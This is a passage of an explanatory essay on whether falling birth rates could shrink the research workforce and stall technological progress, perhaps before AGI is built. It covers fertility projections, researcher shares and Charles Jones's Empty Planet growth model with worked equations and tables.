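# Population Decline, Technological Stagnation and Whether AGI Gets Built

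## The argument and the ideas behind it

Birth rates in more than half of the world's countries are now too low to keep their populations constant in the long run, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Several economists and philosophers think this could eventually stop technological progress, because fewer people make fewer discoveries, and if the population keeps shrinking, the rate of new ideas slows towards zero. Progress might stall before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. If AGI is still some way off at that point, it may come centuries late or never.

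The mathematics comes from the economist Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), in which technology and living standards level off at a finite ceiling if the population shrinks steadily. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. The economist Robin Hanson applied the reasoning to AI on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he expects at most a century's worth of further innovation before a pause that could last for centuries. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, his book on the interests of future generations, the philosopher William MacAskill gives a 35 percent probability to growth slowing towards stagnation this century, more than to any other course he considers.

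### Five claims in a chain

Spelled out, the argument is a chain of five claims:

1. The world's population falls and goes on falling.
2. Research effort, the amount of work that goes into finding new ideas, falls with it.
3. Discovery slows towards zero.
4. AGI needs more discovery than the world has left, and AI short of AGI cannot make up for the missing researchers.
5. The stagnation lasts.

Any of them could be false. Birth rates might recover. Jones notes that his model could fail to predict the future if mortality fell to zero or if groups with many children spread. Research effort could hold up in a shrinking world if a larger share of people became researchers.

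It is open to dispute whether discovery depends on population size at all. *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, summarises work finding that countries with lower birth rates patent more in fields such as automation and have faster productivity growth. This is evidence against the argument, but weaker than it looks, because a country with few births can still borrow ideas from the rest of the world, whereas the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas.

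The claim about AGI combines two conditions. AGI might need little beyond what researchers already know, in which case a shortage of new ideas late this century would come too late to matter. Or AI might take over enough of the research to keep discovery going without people. *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, a GovAI webinar transcript, compares the two futures. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, put AI into the usual growth equations and found that growth could accelerate without limit if machines did all the work of finding ideas. Charles ("Chad") Jones put a falling population into similar equations and got the Empty Planet result. Benjamin Jones added that a few research tasks that resist automation would rule out unlimited acceleration, though growth could still speed up. The two futures therefore differ mainly in what machines turn out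 to be able to do, and less in their economics.

Hanson does not think a stagnation would last for ever. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, also on Overcoming Bias, he expects several centuries of decline, after which insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, repopulate the world. He expects these groups to discard many present-day innovations, which could make a restart harder. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, another of his posts, he says innovation would not return to its old pace until the economy had regrown to its old size.

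Neither Jones nor Hanson defends the whole argument. Jones's argument ends with technology stalling. He writes that his results "are not a forecast" and names AI among the things that could keep growth going. Hanson goes further and doubts that human-level AI will arrive in time, but in his account innovation eventually restarts. The conclusion that nobody ever builds AGI comes from combining their work and adding a claim neither makes, that the stagnation is permanent.

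The argument as a whole is also less likely to hold than any one of its claims, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of each claim given the earlier ones. Someone who gave each of the five claims a conditional probability of 70 percent, which is fairly generous, would give the conclusion about 17 percent.

### Fertility, replacement and momentum

The total fertility rate of a given year is the number of children a woman would have over her life if, at each age, she had children at that year's rate for women of that age. It may not match the number of children any actual woman has. When many women delay having children, the rate drops for a while, even if they all eventually have as many as their mothers did.

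Replacement is the fertility rate that keeps a population constant in the long run, leaving migration aside. It is slightly above two because some girls die before they can have children and because slightly more boys than girls are born. The United Nations uses 2.1. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the global figure is nearer 2.20, since mortality and the ratio of boys to girls at birth vary between countries. Qazinform's news report *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives their estimate of actual fertility in 2026 as no higher than 2.19, against 2.23 in the United Nations projection. They concede that the 0.01 gap between 2.19 and their replacement rate of 2.20 is within measurement error.

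Small differences around this line have large consequences because they compound. Jones told Gilson (2022), in *Baby Bust*, that the population grows for ever if fertility is "slightly above 2.0 or 2.1" and shrinks for ever if it is "slightly below". Hanson calculates that, with generations of 30 years, the population halves every 60 years at 1.48 children per woman and every 30 years at 1.05.

A population does not start to shrink on the day its fertility falls below replacement, and demographers call the reason population momentum. Past growth leaves a country with far more young people than old, and when the young grow up they have many children between them even if each couple has few. Take an imaginary country in which every generation has been twice as large as the one before, and suppose that fertility suddenly drops from 4 to 1.6, so that each generation is now only 80 percent as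 large as its parents' (early deaths left aside):

| | Children | Parents | Grandparents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When fertility drops | 200 | 100 | 50 | 350 |
| One generation later | 160 | 200 | 100 | 460 |
| Two generations later | 128 | 160 | 200 | 488 |
| Three generations later | 102 | 128 | 160 | 390 |

A population keeps growing for two generations after fertility falls below replacement, and then shrinks. India's fertility is already below replacement, but Down To Earth's *World population day* reports that the country's population will keep growing until the mid-2060s. For the whole world, the United Nations attributes 79 percent of the growth it expects up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to this momentum. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Dean Spears interprets the United Nations figures to mean that the world average will reach two children per woman in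 2064 and the population will peak twenty years later, in 2084.

More important for research, the table's middle column shows that the working-age population peaks a generation before the total population. The United Nations similarly projects that the number of women aged 15 to 49 will peak in the late 2050s at around 2.2 billion, while the total population will peak in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion. Researchers come from the working-age population, so the pool of potential scientists could start to shrink while the total population is still growing.

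The date when world population will start to fall is disputed. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about nine billion in roughly 2056. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, a reply to MacAskill on depopulation, write that the entire field of population science expects the decline to begin within the lives of children born today. On either date, population momentum gives the world some decades of large research workforces before the argument starts to apply.

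### Why one idea serves everyone

Economists who make this argument expect a smaller population to be worse off in the long run, even though each person would have more land and machines, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Only one farmer can drive a tractor at a time, but every farmer can use a better method of rotating crops without leaving less of it for the others. Economists call goods like the tractor rival and ideas non-rival.

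Jones puts this into an equation for total output:

Y = A^σ × N

Output is Y = A^σN, where N is the number of people, A is the stock of ideas and σ (sigma) measures how strongly ideas raise output. Dividing both sides by N gives income per person, which is A^σ. Income per person depends on the whole stock of ideas because each person works with all of it. If A were a stock of tractors, income per person would depend on the number of tractors per person.

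It follows that a larger population can make each of its members richer. Jones gave Gilson the example of a group in which every person has one idea a year. If the group has a thousand people, each of them has a thousand new ideas to use every year. Doubling the group to two thousand doubles the number of new ideas available to each person, and shrinking it to five hundred halves that number.

Land and other resources are still rival, so more people do crowd them. Jones accepts this but thinks the ideas people create have so far outpaced the problems they create. This interpretation of history is stronger evidence about the past two centuries than about a very crowded planet.

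Because ideas are non-rival, they can also benefit people in other countries, so Japan can keep getting richer while its population shrinks, as long as researchers elsewhere keep making discoveries. Jones writes that the population that matters for any one country is the total across all the countries that create ideas, which may eventually mean all of humanity. Japan's experience is therefore a poor test of what would happen if the world's population shrank.

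Research effort usually means the number of effective researchers, which gives more weight to more productive ones. Research productivity is the rate of technological progress divided by research effort. If technology improves by 1 percent a year with one million researchers, and decades later still improves by 1 percent a year with four million, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Jones draws on case studies by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found falls of this kind, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. The rate of progress is research effort multiplied by research productivity, so when productivity is falling, progress slows even if the number of researchers stays constant, and slows more if that number shrinks.

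### Stagnation, transformative AI and the chance of "never"

Stagnation here means that technological progress slows to almost nothing without a catastrophe causing it. MacAskill likewise separates the two: his four courses for this century include growth that slows towards stagnation and, as a different course, a global disaster that kills billions. Stagnation also doesn't mean that people grow poorer. In Jones's model, incomes rise to a ceiling and stay there, although the introduction to the GovAI webinar describes his scenario as "continuously declining living standards". Incomes fall only if knowledge is also gradually lost, a case he mentions but leaves out of his main results.

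Transformative AI is AI that changes the world economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It overlaps with AGI, but the two are not the same. An AI that could do most laboratory science and no legal work might transform the economy while falling short of AGI, and an AGI that cost more to run than a human professional might change the economy little. Hanson has this second case in mind when he says that escaping stagnation depends on human-level AI that is "cheap-enough". MacAskill's later *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explores the more hopeful possibility that AI systems multiply research effort so fast that centuries of progress happen within a decade. The population argument depends on whether AI can replace researchers before they become scarce, regardless of what that AI is called. Forecasters define AGI in different ways, so a date for one definition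 does not apply to another.

Such forecasts usually give a year by which AGI has an even chance of existing. The year alone is incomplete, because AGI might never be built. A forecaster's probabilities for all future years and for "never" must add up to 100 percent, so raising the probability of "never" lowers the total for the years.

Suppose someone thinks that, if AGI is ever built, there is a 50 percent chance it will be built by 2045. If they are certain it will be built eventually, their overall chance of AGI by 2045 is also 50 percent. If they think there is a 10 percent chance it will never be built, that figure falls to 45 percent, and if they think there is a 30 percent chance, it falls to 35 percent. The year by which they think AGI is more likely than not also gets later, and if they put the chance of never above 50 percent, there is no such year. Many forecasting questions also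 cover only the period up to a fixed date such as 2100, so a pause of three centuries has the same effect on the answer as AGI never being built.

Technological stagnation is one of several things that could prevent AGI from ever being built. Humanity could also die out, civilisation could collapse beyond recovery, governments could permanently ban AGI, or AGI could prove unbuildable or too expensive for anyone to want. Someone who is 80 percent confident of AGI by 2060, before the world's population begins to fall on the United Nations projection, has 20 percent left to divide among stagnation, the other ways AGI might never be built, and AGI arriving after 2060.

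## From fewer births to fewer researchers

How soon the world could run short of researchers depends on how fast its population falls and what share of people do research. Forecasters' estimates of when the decline will begin differ by about thirty years, mostly because they disagree about what will happen in countries where birth rates are already very low.

### Why the projections differ

The most widely used projection is the United Nations central path. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published a lower forecast in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020). According to MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy*, the IHME team thought earlier forecasts relied too much on past trends, mostly from European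 countries, so they directly modelled some causes of falling fertility, such as women's education and access to contraception. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast is lower still.

| Forecast | Children per woman in 2100 | Peak year | Peak population | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, central path (2024) | about 1.86 | mid-2080s | 10.3 billion | 10.2 billion |
| IHME (2020) | 1.66 | 2064 | 9.73 billion | 8.79 billion |
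| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) | about 1.36 | about 2056 | about 9 billion | about 7.0 billion |

Geruso and Spears gave the two higher fertility figures in 2023, so the United Nations figure is from the previous edition of its projections. IHME's population figures are on its web page *Health forecasting*. Part of the last row is inferred from the United Nations low-fertility scenario, because Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that this scenario and his own are "on top of each other". Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) gives the United Nations scenario's population as 8.9 billion in 2053 and 7.0 billion in 2100. The United Nations constructs the scenario by subtracting half a child per woman from its central fertility path, which gives about 1.36.

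The United Nations' and IHME's fertility assumptions differ by 0.2 children per woman, and their population projections for 2100 differ by 1.4 billion people. The speed of the fertility decline also matters. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, assumes almost the same fertility in 2100 as IHME but expects the population to peak about a decade later.

None of these forecasters expects a return to replacement. For 24 countries with very low fertility and populations already past their peak, the United Nations puts the chance of getting back to 2.1 within thirty years at 0.1 percent. It does assume a partial recovery, so in a country now at one child per woman, fertility drifts part of the way back towards a long-run average. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound, as women who postponed having children eventually have some of them. In concluding remarks reproduced in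 Sawyer's *New Paper* (2026), they guess that East Asia will stay near 1, Latin America will settle around 1.2 and Northern Europe might hold near 1.5.

Recent data favour the lower forecasts. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and found that 219 of the country trends were negative and none was levelling off, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). In 37 countries with recent data, births were 9.3 percent below the United Nations projection, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The United Nations expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, and there were 230,000. It projected about 1.05 million births in Türkiye for 2026, but the country recorded 895,374 in 2025, according to the Turkish newspaper article *Doğum oranında Hindistan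 Çin'e fark attı*. For the Philippines, the United Nations estimate is 1.9 children per woman, while the latest national survey found 1.7, according to the news report *UN agency* (2026).

World fertility also fell from 2.6 in 2007 to 2.2 in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, or about 0.022 a year. If that pace continued, it would reach 2.1 around 2030, whereas the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) reports a projected date of around 2050. It would reach 1.86, the level the United Nations expected for 2100, in the early 2040s. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) finds that countries whose birth and death rates began to fall later have gone through the change much faster, which matters for the African countries still at the start of it.

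Some of the recent shortfall may only reflect postponed births. Fernández-Villaverde also suggests that the United Nations is slow to lower its projections because its population division spent sixty years warning of overpopulation. That is speculation about motives, and the organisation did raise its estimate of the chance of a population peak this century from around 30 percent in 2013 to 80 percent in 2024. Some official forecasts are higher than those of the United Nations. RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), a Russian news item about a US Census Bureau report, gives 10.23 billion people in 2060, against 10.0 billion in the United Nations projection.

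Wood Mackenzie expected the United Nations to publish new population projections in July 2026 and doubted that any revision would go as far as the low scenario. Aris was still using the 2024 figures when he compared the forecasts in late August.

### Turning fertility into a rate of decline

Growth models need the yearly rate at which the population shrinks, written η (eta). Suppose fertility stays at F, replacement is R and a generation lasts T years. Each generation is then F/R times as large as the one before, and the yearly rate of decline is

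η = ln(R/F) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take Hanson's example of 1.48 children per woman, with replacement at 2.1 and generations of 30 years. Each generation is 1.48/2.1, or about 70 percent, as large as its parents'. The logarithm of 2.1/1.48 is 0.35, and dividing by 30 gives 0.0117, so the population shrinks by about 1.2 percent a year and halves roughly every 60 years.

| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | η (yearly decline) | Years to halve |
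|---|---|---|---|
| 1.86 | 89% | 0.4% | 171 |
| 1.66 | 79% | 0.8% | 88 |
| 1.48 | 70% | 1.2% | 59 |
| 1.36 | 65% | 1.4% | 48 |
| 1.20 | 57% | 1.9% | 37 |

A population reaches these long-run rates only after its momentum has run out. Geruso and Spears's projection provides a check on them. It follows the United Nations path to 2100, after which fertility settles at 1.66, and births fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350. That is an average decline of 0.6 percent a year, slightly below the table's 0.8 percent, as expected when most of the fall comes after 2100. Literary Hub's *After the Spike*, an extract from their book, describes a population falling from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within three hundred years, an average decline of at least 0.5 percent a year.

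Fernández-Villaverde gave Thompson a calculation that fits the formula less well. He said that if Thailand kept its fertility of 0.8 for 200 years without immigration, its population would fall from 63 million to two million. That is a decline of 1.7 percent a year, but at 0.8 the formula gives 3.2 percent, which would leave well under a million people. He called it a "crazy forecast", but if anything it understates how quickly a population shrinks at such low fertility.

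The world's population would decline much more slowly this century. Even in the low scenario, it falls by an average of 0.5 percent a year, from 8.9 billion in 2053 to 7.0 billion in 2100, which is about its 2011 level. Declines of 1 to 2 percent a year would mostly come in the next century.

### Population times the share who do research

The number of researchers is the population multiplied by the share of people who do research:

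researchers = N × s

N is the population and s is the research share. The number of researchers therefore grows at the growth rate of s minus η, the rate of population decline. If the population shrinks by 1.2 percent a year while the share rises by 2 percent a year, the number of researchers grows by about 0.8 percent a year. China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, but the country has kept adding researchers.

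Statistical agencies count researchers in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, counted nearly nine million researchers this way in 2018, a little over one for every thousand people. The number had grown by about 14 percent over the previous four years, roughly three times as fast as the population, so researchers' share of the population was rising by about 2 percent a year.

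The share of people who work as researchers varies widely between countries. In the same count, South Korea had about eight researchers per thousand people, the United States a little over four, China 1.3, and sub-Saharan Africa about 0.1. China, Japan, Germany and Russia together employed more than a third of the world's researchers, and the populations of all four have peaked.

If the share rises to k times its present level and stays there, the increase offsets ln(k)/η years of decline. In the table below, doubling the share offsets one halving of the population.

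| Rise in the world's research share | At 1.86 children per woman | At 1.48 | At 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women do research at the same rate as men (×1.33) | 70 years | 25 years | 15 years |
| Doubles | 170 years | 60 years | 35 years |
| Reaches roughly the American level (×3.5) | 310 years | 105 years | 65 years |
| Reaches the South Korean level (×7) | 480 years | 165 years | 105 years |

In the IHME forecast, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections*, China's working-age population falls from about 950 million to just over 350 million by the end of the century, or 1.2 percent a year, the same rate as in Hanson's example. To keep the same number of researchers, China would need to increase their share by a factor of about 2.7, from 1.3 per thousand to about 3.5 per thousand, which is less than half of South Korea's current share.

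The share of people who work as researchers would stop rising far short of 100 percent, but the population could keep shrinking. If fertility stays below replacement, the number of researchers must therefore eventually fall, and a rising share can only delay this.

### Who could still become a researcher

Women make up about a third of the world's researchers. If they were as likely as men to be researchers, the total would grow by a third (first row of the table).

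Many talented children never enter research. The economist Alex Bell and colleagues linked American patent records to tax records and estimated that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families became inventors at the same rate as white men from high-income families. A fourfold rise would offset two halvings of the population, which would take about 120 years at 1.48 children per woman. The estimate already includes the gain from women, so the two gains overlap, and it covers only one rich country.

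The quality of the additional researchers also matters. If a country doubles its research workforce by accepting weaker candidates, research effort less than doubles. If it does so by removing barriers that kept out able people, the newcomers may be as good as the existing researchers. Bell's results suggest that the United States has a large pool of such people, and countries where many able children never finish school probably have a larger one.

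Most of the world's population growth will come from sub-Saharan Africa. NZ Doctor's *Dramatic declines in global fertility rates set to transform global population patterns*, a summary of IHME's 2024 forecast, says that high fertility in western and eastern sub-Saharan Africa will keep populations there growing throughout the century. But by 2100, according to IHME's *Fertility forecasts and their implications for population growth* (2024), 97 percent of countries and territories will have fertility too low to sustain their populations. The United Nations projects 7.7 million births in Nigeria in 2026, about as many as the 7.8 million in China in 2025 implied by Wood Mackenzie's figures for China's birth rate and population.

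At present rates, this shift lowers the share of the world's people who are researchers. South Korea has about eight thousand researchers per million people, while sub-Saharan Africa has about a hundred. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the United Nations expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to fall by a third by 2054. If the whole working-age population of China, Japan, Germany and Russia fell by about as much, and the share of people doing research in each country stayed the same, the world would lose more than a tenth of its researchers. Population growth in Africa would replace few of them.

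Africa's share will probably rise, since education and incomes are rising there, but it starts very low. Even if it grew by 5 percent a year, which would be fast, sub-Saharan Africa would need almost fifty years to reach today's world average.

Many countries outside Africa have a shorter opportunity. According to the United Nations, the working-age share of the population will keep rising in about 100 countries between now and 2054, so each worker will have fewer children and old people to support. The Philippines has roughly 34 million people aged 10 to 24, 29 percent of its population, and its fertility is already below replacement. If it sends many of them to university, it could add researchers for decades after its births begin to fall. Later cohorts will be smaller, so it will not have as large an opportunity again.

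### An older research workforce

A shrinking population is also an older one. IHME's 2020 forecast has 2.37 billion people over 65 in 2100 and 1.7 billion under 20.

The effect on researchers is smaller than one might expect from those numbers. Suppose people do research from age 25 to 65 and none die before 65. About 54 percent of researchers are then between 30 and 50 in a population that has long grown by 2 percent a year, compared with about 47 percent in one that has long shrunk by 1.2 percent a year. Benjamin Jones has found that Nobel prizewinners most often made their discoveries in their thirties and forties, so the shift may reduce originality somewhat. But the share of researchers in those age groups falls by only about a seventh, and Jones also found that the typical age at discovery has been rising.

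Longer careers could make up for some of the decline. The IMF recommends investing in health and education so that people can keep working productively well past the usual retirement age. If researchers worked until 70 instead of 65, the number at work would rise by about an eighth, a one-time gain that would offset about ten years of decline at 1.2 percent a year.

Ageing may do more damage through government budgets. According to US Census Bureau figures reported by RZN.info, the number of people over 65 will rise from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion in 2060. Pensions and care will compete with research for money and educated workers. Fernández-Villaverde describes young Spaniards who accept paying a quarter of their income in taxes for pensions but object to paying half. A government under that pressure could cut research well before its country ran short of people able to do it.

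### When research effort would peak without AI

Any estimated date depends on assumptions about the share of people who do research, so the dates here are simply calculated from the figures above. They don't account for AI, pro-birth policy or the spread of groups with many children.

The earliest plausible date for the peak in the number of researchers is around 2050, assuming that the population follows Fernández-Villaverde's path and the share of people worldwide who do research stays constant. Births have been falling since the early 2010s, so the number of people reaching their mid-twenties each year will start to fall in the late 2030s, and by about 2050 it will be too small to replace those retiring or dying. Everyone who will be 25 or older in 2050 is already alive, so a recovery in birth rates could not change this date much. Keeping the worldwide share constant still requires poorer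 countries to raise their shares, because population growth is concentrated where few people do research. If every country's share stayed constant, the peak would come sooner, perhaps in the 2030s.

In the United Nations' central projection, the number of researchers peaks around 2070 if they remain a fixed share of people aged 25 to 64. The number of women aged 15 to 49 peaks earlier, in the late 2050s, because they are on average about twelve years younger than people aged 25 to 64.

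Holding the research share constant is pessimistic, though, because it has been rising by about 2 percent a year. If it kept rising at that pace, the world would reach roughly the American level around 2080. If the rise stopped there, research effort would peak then on either population path, because neither has the population shrinking by 2 percent a year by that date. If the share went on rising to South Korea's level, the peak would come around 2115. The share would rise more slowly as it neared its ceiling, so the peak would come somewhat earlier than these dates. If the share rose half as fast, research effort would still peak in the last decades of the century on Fernández-Villaverde's path, but with far fewer researchers.

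The range is therefore about 2050 to 2115, and a peak around 2080 seems the most reasonable single guess. That guess is sensitive to how fast the research share grows, and the 2 percent figure is based on only four years of data. The number of people working on AI could keep growing after the total number of researchers peaks, by drawing researchers from other fields.

How long research effort takes to fall back to today's level depends on how high it peaks. If the share of people who work as researchers stays constant and population follows Fernández-Villaverde's path, research effort would return to today's level within about thirty years of the peak. If the share reached the American level by 2080, the world would have about four times as many researchers as in 2018. If their number then fell by 1.2 percent a year, it would not return to the 2018 level until the late 2100s.

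## Idea production when the population shrinks

Jones calculated that a steadily shrinking population would discover only a finite amount over its whole future. Technology therefore levels off in his model, even though people keep having ideas.

### The three equations

The model has three lines:

Y = A^σ × N

growth of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

N = N0 × e^(−ηt)

The top line, the output equation, sets income per person equal to A^σ, where A is technology. The middle line, the idea production function, gives the yearly percentage growth in A that N people produce. In the bottom line, the population falls at a constant rate η from its starting size N0.

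In that function, α (alpha) sets how productive research is, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly the rate of discovery depends on the number of people. Doubling the number of people doubles the rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68 percent if λ is 3/4, because some people duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, they get no harder. If β is 3, the same number of people produces an eighth as much growth once technology has doubled.

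In Jones's model, everyone both makes goods and has ideas, so N is the whole population. He sets σ to 1, because ideas can't be observed directly and their unit of measurement has to be chosen. Income per person then equals A, so any ceiling on technology is also a ceiling on income.

### If ideas never get harder to find

Around 1990, the economist Paul Romer and others built the first models of growth through ideas, and in effect they assumed that β was zero. In these models, technology grows at a constant rate forever if the population is constant.

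Now let the population shrink. Take λ = 1 and call the initial growth rate of technology g, so that g = α × N0. Putting the population equation into the idea equation gives

growth of A = g × e^(−ηt)

The growth rate of A is the rate of change of ln A. Adding up growth from today to year t therefore gives

ln A = ln A0 + (g/η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

where A0 is today's technology. As t increases, e^(−ηt) shrinks to nothing, and A approaches

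ceiling = A0 × exp(g/η)

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x.

If g and η are both 1 percent, technology grows by 1 percent in the first year, about 0.99 percent in the second and about 0.98 percent in the third. The growth rates never reach zero, but they add up to only 100 percent. Compounded continuously, that multiplies technology by e, or about 2.7, so income ends up about 170 percent above today's level.

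### If ideas get harder to find

Jones and others later developed semi-endogenous growth models, in which β is above zero. In these, technology itself holds back further growth, so the equation needs one more step. Moving every A to the left-hand side gives

A^(β−1) dA = α × N0^λ × e^(−ληt) dt

Integrating both sides from today to year t gives

(A^β − A0^β) / β = (α × N0^λ / (λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

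The initial growth rate is now g = α × N0^λ × A0^(−β). Dividing through by A0^β and solving for A gives

A = A0 × [1 + (βg/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

The last bracket again goes to 1 as t increases, which leaves

ceiling = A0 × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

This is the Empty Planet result in its general form. For very small β, the ceiling approaches the exponential formula.

For the values of β and λ, Jones draws on the case studies by Bloom and colleagues, which put β at about 3 if λ is 1 and at about 2 if λ is 3/4. With g and η still at 1 percent, the ceilings are

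β = 3, λ = 1: (1 + 3)^(1/3) = 1.59

β = 2, λ = 3/4: (1 + 2.67)^(1/2) = 1.91

Income therefore ends 60 to 90 percent above today's level, compared with 170 percent when β is zero and ideas never get harder to find. At its present pace of 1 percent a year, technology would produce the 60 to 90 percent gain in 46 to 65 years. Hanson's estimate of "at most a century's worth" of remaining innovation is higher, and matches the case where β is zero.

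### How long the slowdown takes

Jones also calculates a half-life, the time technology takes to rise halfway from today's level to its ceiling. He gives 85 to 133 years for the two measured cases and around 250 years for β = 0, and says these use the same parameter values as his ceilings.

The published half-lives do not match those values. With a population shrinking by 1 percent a year, the half-life formula in his appendix gives 49 and 73 years for the measured cases and 97 years for β = 0. It gives his published numbers when the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the rate he uses later in the paper. His ceilings and half-lives therefore assume different rates of population decline. A faster decline lowers the ceiling and brings technology close to it sooner.

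The table applies both of his formulas to several rates of decline, assuming initial growth of 1 percent. Each cell gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's income, and then the half-life.

| Yearly population decline | Children per woman (approximate) | β = 0 | β = 2, λ = 3/4 | β = 3, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.86 | 12.2×, 351 years | 2.8×, 161 years | 2.0×, 102 years |
| 0.5% | 1.81 | 7.4×, 252 years | 2.5×, 133 years | 1.9×, 86 years |
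| 1.0% | 1.56 | 2.7×, 97 years | 1.9×, 73 years | 1.6×, 49 years |
| 1.2% | 1.48 | 2.3×, 77 years | 1.8×, 62 years | 1.5×, 42 years |
| 1.9% | 1.20 | 1.7×, 44 years | 1.6×, 41 years | 1.4×, 29 years |

The rate of decline matters much more if β is zero than if it is 2 or 3. Between the top and bottom rows, the ceiling falls by a factor of seven in the β = 0 column and by about a third in the β = 3 column. Someone who accepts the measured values of β can expect income to level off at between 1.4 and 2.8 times today's, even if they are quite unsure about future birth rates.

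The income ceiling also depends on the starting growth rate. In slides for a 2021 talk, Jones used 2 percent growth with a 1 percent population decline, and income ended at 7.4 times today's level for β = 0 and 1.9 times for β = 3. These ceilings are the same as in the 0.5 percent row because, for a given β, they depend only on the ratio of g to η. His published paper uses 1 percent growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not account for.

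### Why a constant population has no ceiling

The key difference between constant and shrinking populations is the total amount of research each will ever do. If λ = 1, a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year does 0.99 times this year's research next year, about 0.98 times the year after, and so on. Over all time, these amounts add up to 100 times this year's research, which a constant population would do in a century.

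Technology in the model depends only on this running total. If S is the research done so far, in years of today's effort, then

A = A0 × (1 + βgS)^(1/β)

With a constant population, S reaches 100, the shrinking population's ceiling, after a hundred years and continues to grow without limit. Progress keeps slowing because ideas are still getting harder to find, but the constant population eventually reaches any given level of technology.

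The next table shows income per person as a multiple of today's for three populations, with β = 3, λ = 1 and initial growth of 1 percent.

| Years from now | Population grows 1% a year | Population constant | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 7.62 | 2.52 | 1.58 |

Constant and shrinking populations lead to similar results for the first century. Growth slows sharply in both cases, mostly because ideas get harder to find. After a hundred years, it has fallen from 1 percent a year to 0.25 percent with a constant population and 0.13 percent with a shrinking one. If the population shrank by only 0.1 percent a year, the gap would be hard to notice even after two centuries, when income would be 1.86 times today's, compared with 1.91 times with a constant population. Jones's contrast between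 exponential growth and an empty planet therefore concerns the very long run, and it would take many centuries to appear if the decline were slow enough.

If AGI needs technology above the ceiling, a shrinking population never builds it without help from machines, whereas a constant one eventually does, though it could take a long time. With β = 3, a constant population would need about 230 years to double today's technology and more than 4,000 years to multiply it by five.

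A small population is also different from a shrinking one. In Romer's 1990 model, a population below a certain size does no research, because the market for a new idea is too small to reward anyone for finding it. In Jones's model, people have ideas in the course of ordinary work, so even a tiny population produces some, and a constant population of any size makes progress without limit.

### What the model leaves out

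In the model, the population starts shrinking today, and research effort shrinks with it. In the real world, a rising research share could postpone that fall for decades. If research effort grew by 2 percent a year until 2080 and then fell by 1 percent a year, total future research would be nearly four times as large as if the decline began now. But the ceiling would rise only from 1.6 to 2.3 times today's income with β = 3, and from 1.9 to 2.9 times with β = 2. A later peak delays the slowdown considerably but raises the final income level less, because the extra researchers work on harder problems.

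Jones argues in a footnote that better education could offset a steady fall in the number of researchers only if their quality grew exponentially forever. Each generation would then have to gain more from its sixteen years of schooling than the last one did, and he knows of no evidence that the returns to education rise in this way. He thinks it more natural to assume that sixteen years of school bring each generation to the same high level. Education would then raise research effort only once, as a higher research share does.

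He also mentions work suggesting that people can keep moving to cities after the total population starts to fall. If city dwellers produce more new ideas per person than others, urbanisation would delay the ceiling. This gain is also temporary, because it ends once nearly everyone lives in a city.

Later in the paper, he drops the simplifying assumption of a fixed rate of decline and lets parents choose how many children to have. They weigh the time children take against the pleasure of having descendants, but ignore the chance that a child will have ideas that benefit everybody. Their choices can make the population shrink permanently, which again leads to the Empty Planet result. Birth rates in the model can therefore stay low without an outside force, but only if parents' preferences stay the same for centuries, which is a lot to assume.

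The model also has only one stock of ideas, A, so a better battery and a better hospital rota both add to it. AI research could be much easier or much harder to advance than the average field, so a ceiling on overall productivity would not determine the level at which AI stops improving.

Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the possibility of machines doing the research. In the equations, AI that did research would add a component to N that need not shrink.

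### Can capital make up for missing people?

Some economists have challenged the claim that incomes stop growing. *The Effects of Negative Population Growth* (Sasaki and Hoshida, 2017) uses a semi-endogenous model with a separate research sector, in which output per person keeps growing in the long run even though the population is falling. This growth comes from capital, meaning machines, buildings and roads. If the capital remains while the population falls, each person has more of it.

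Jones replies that this works only because they assume that capital never wears out. His point follows from the standard equation for capital per person:

growth of K/N = s × (Y/K) − δ + η

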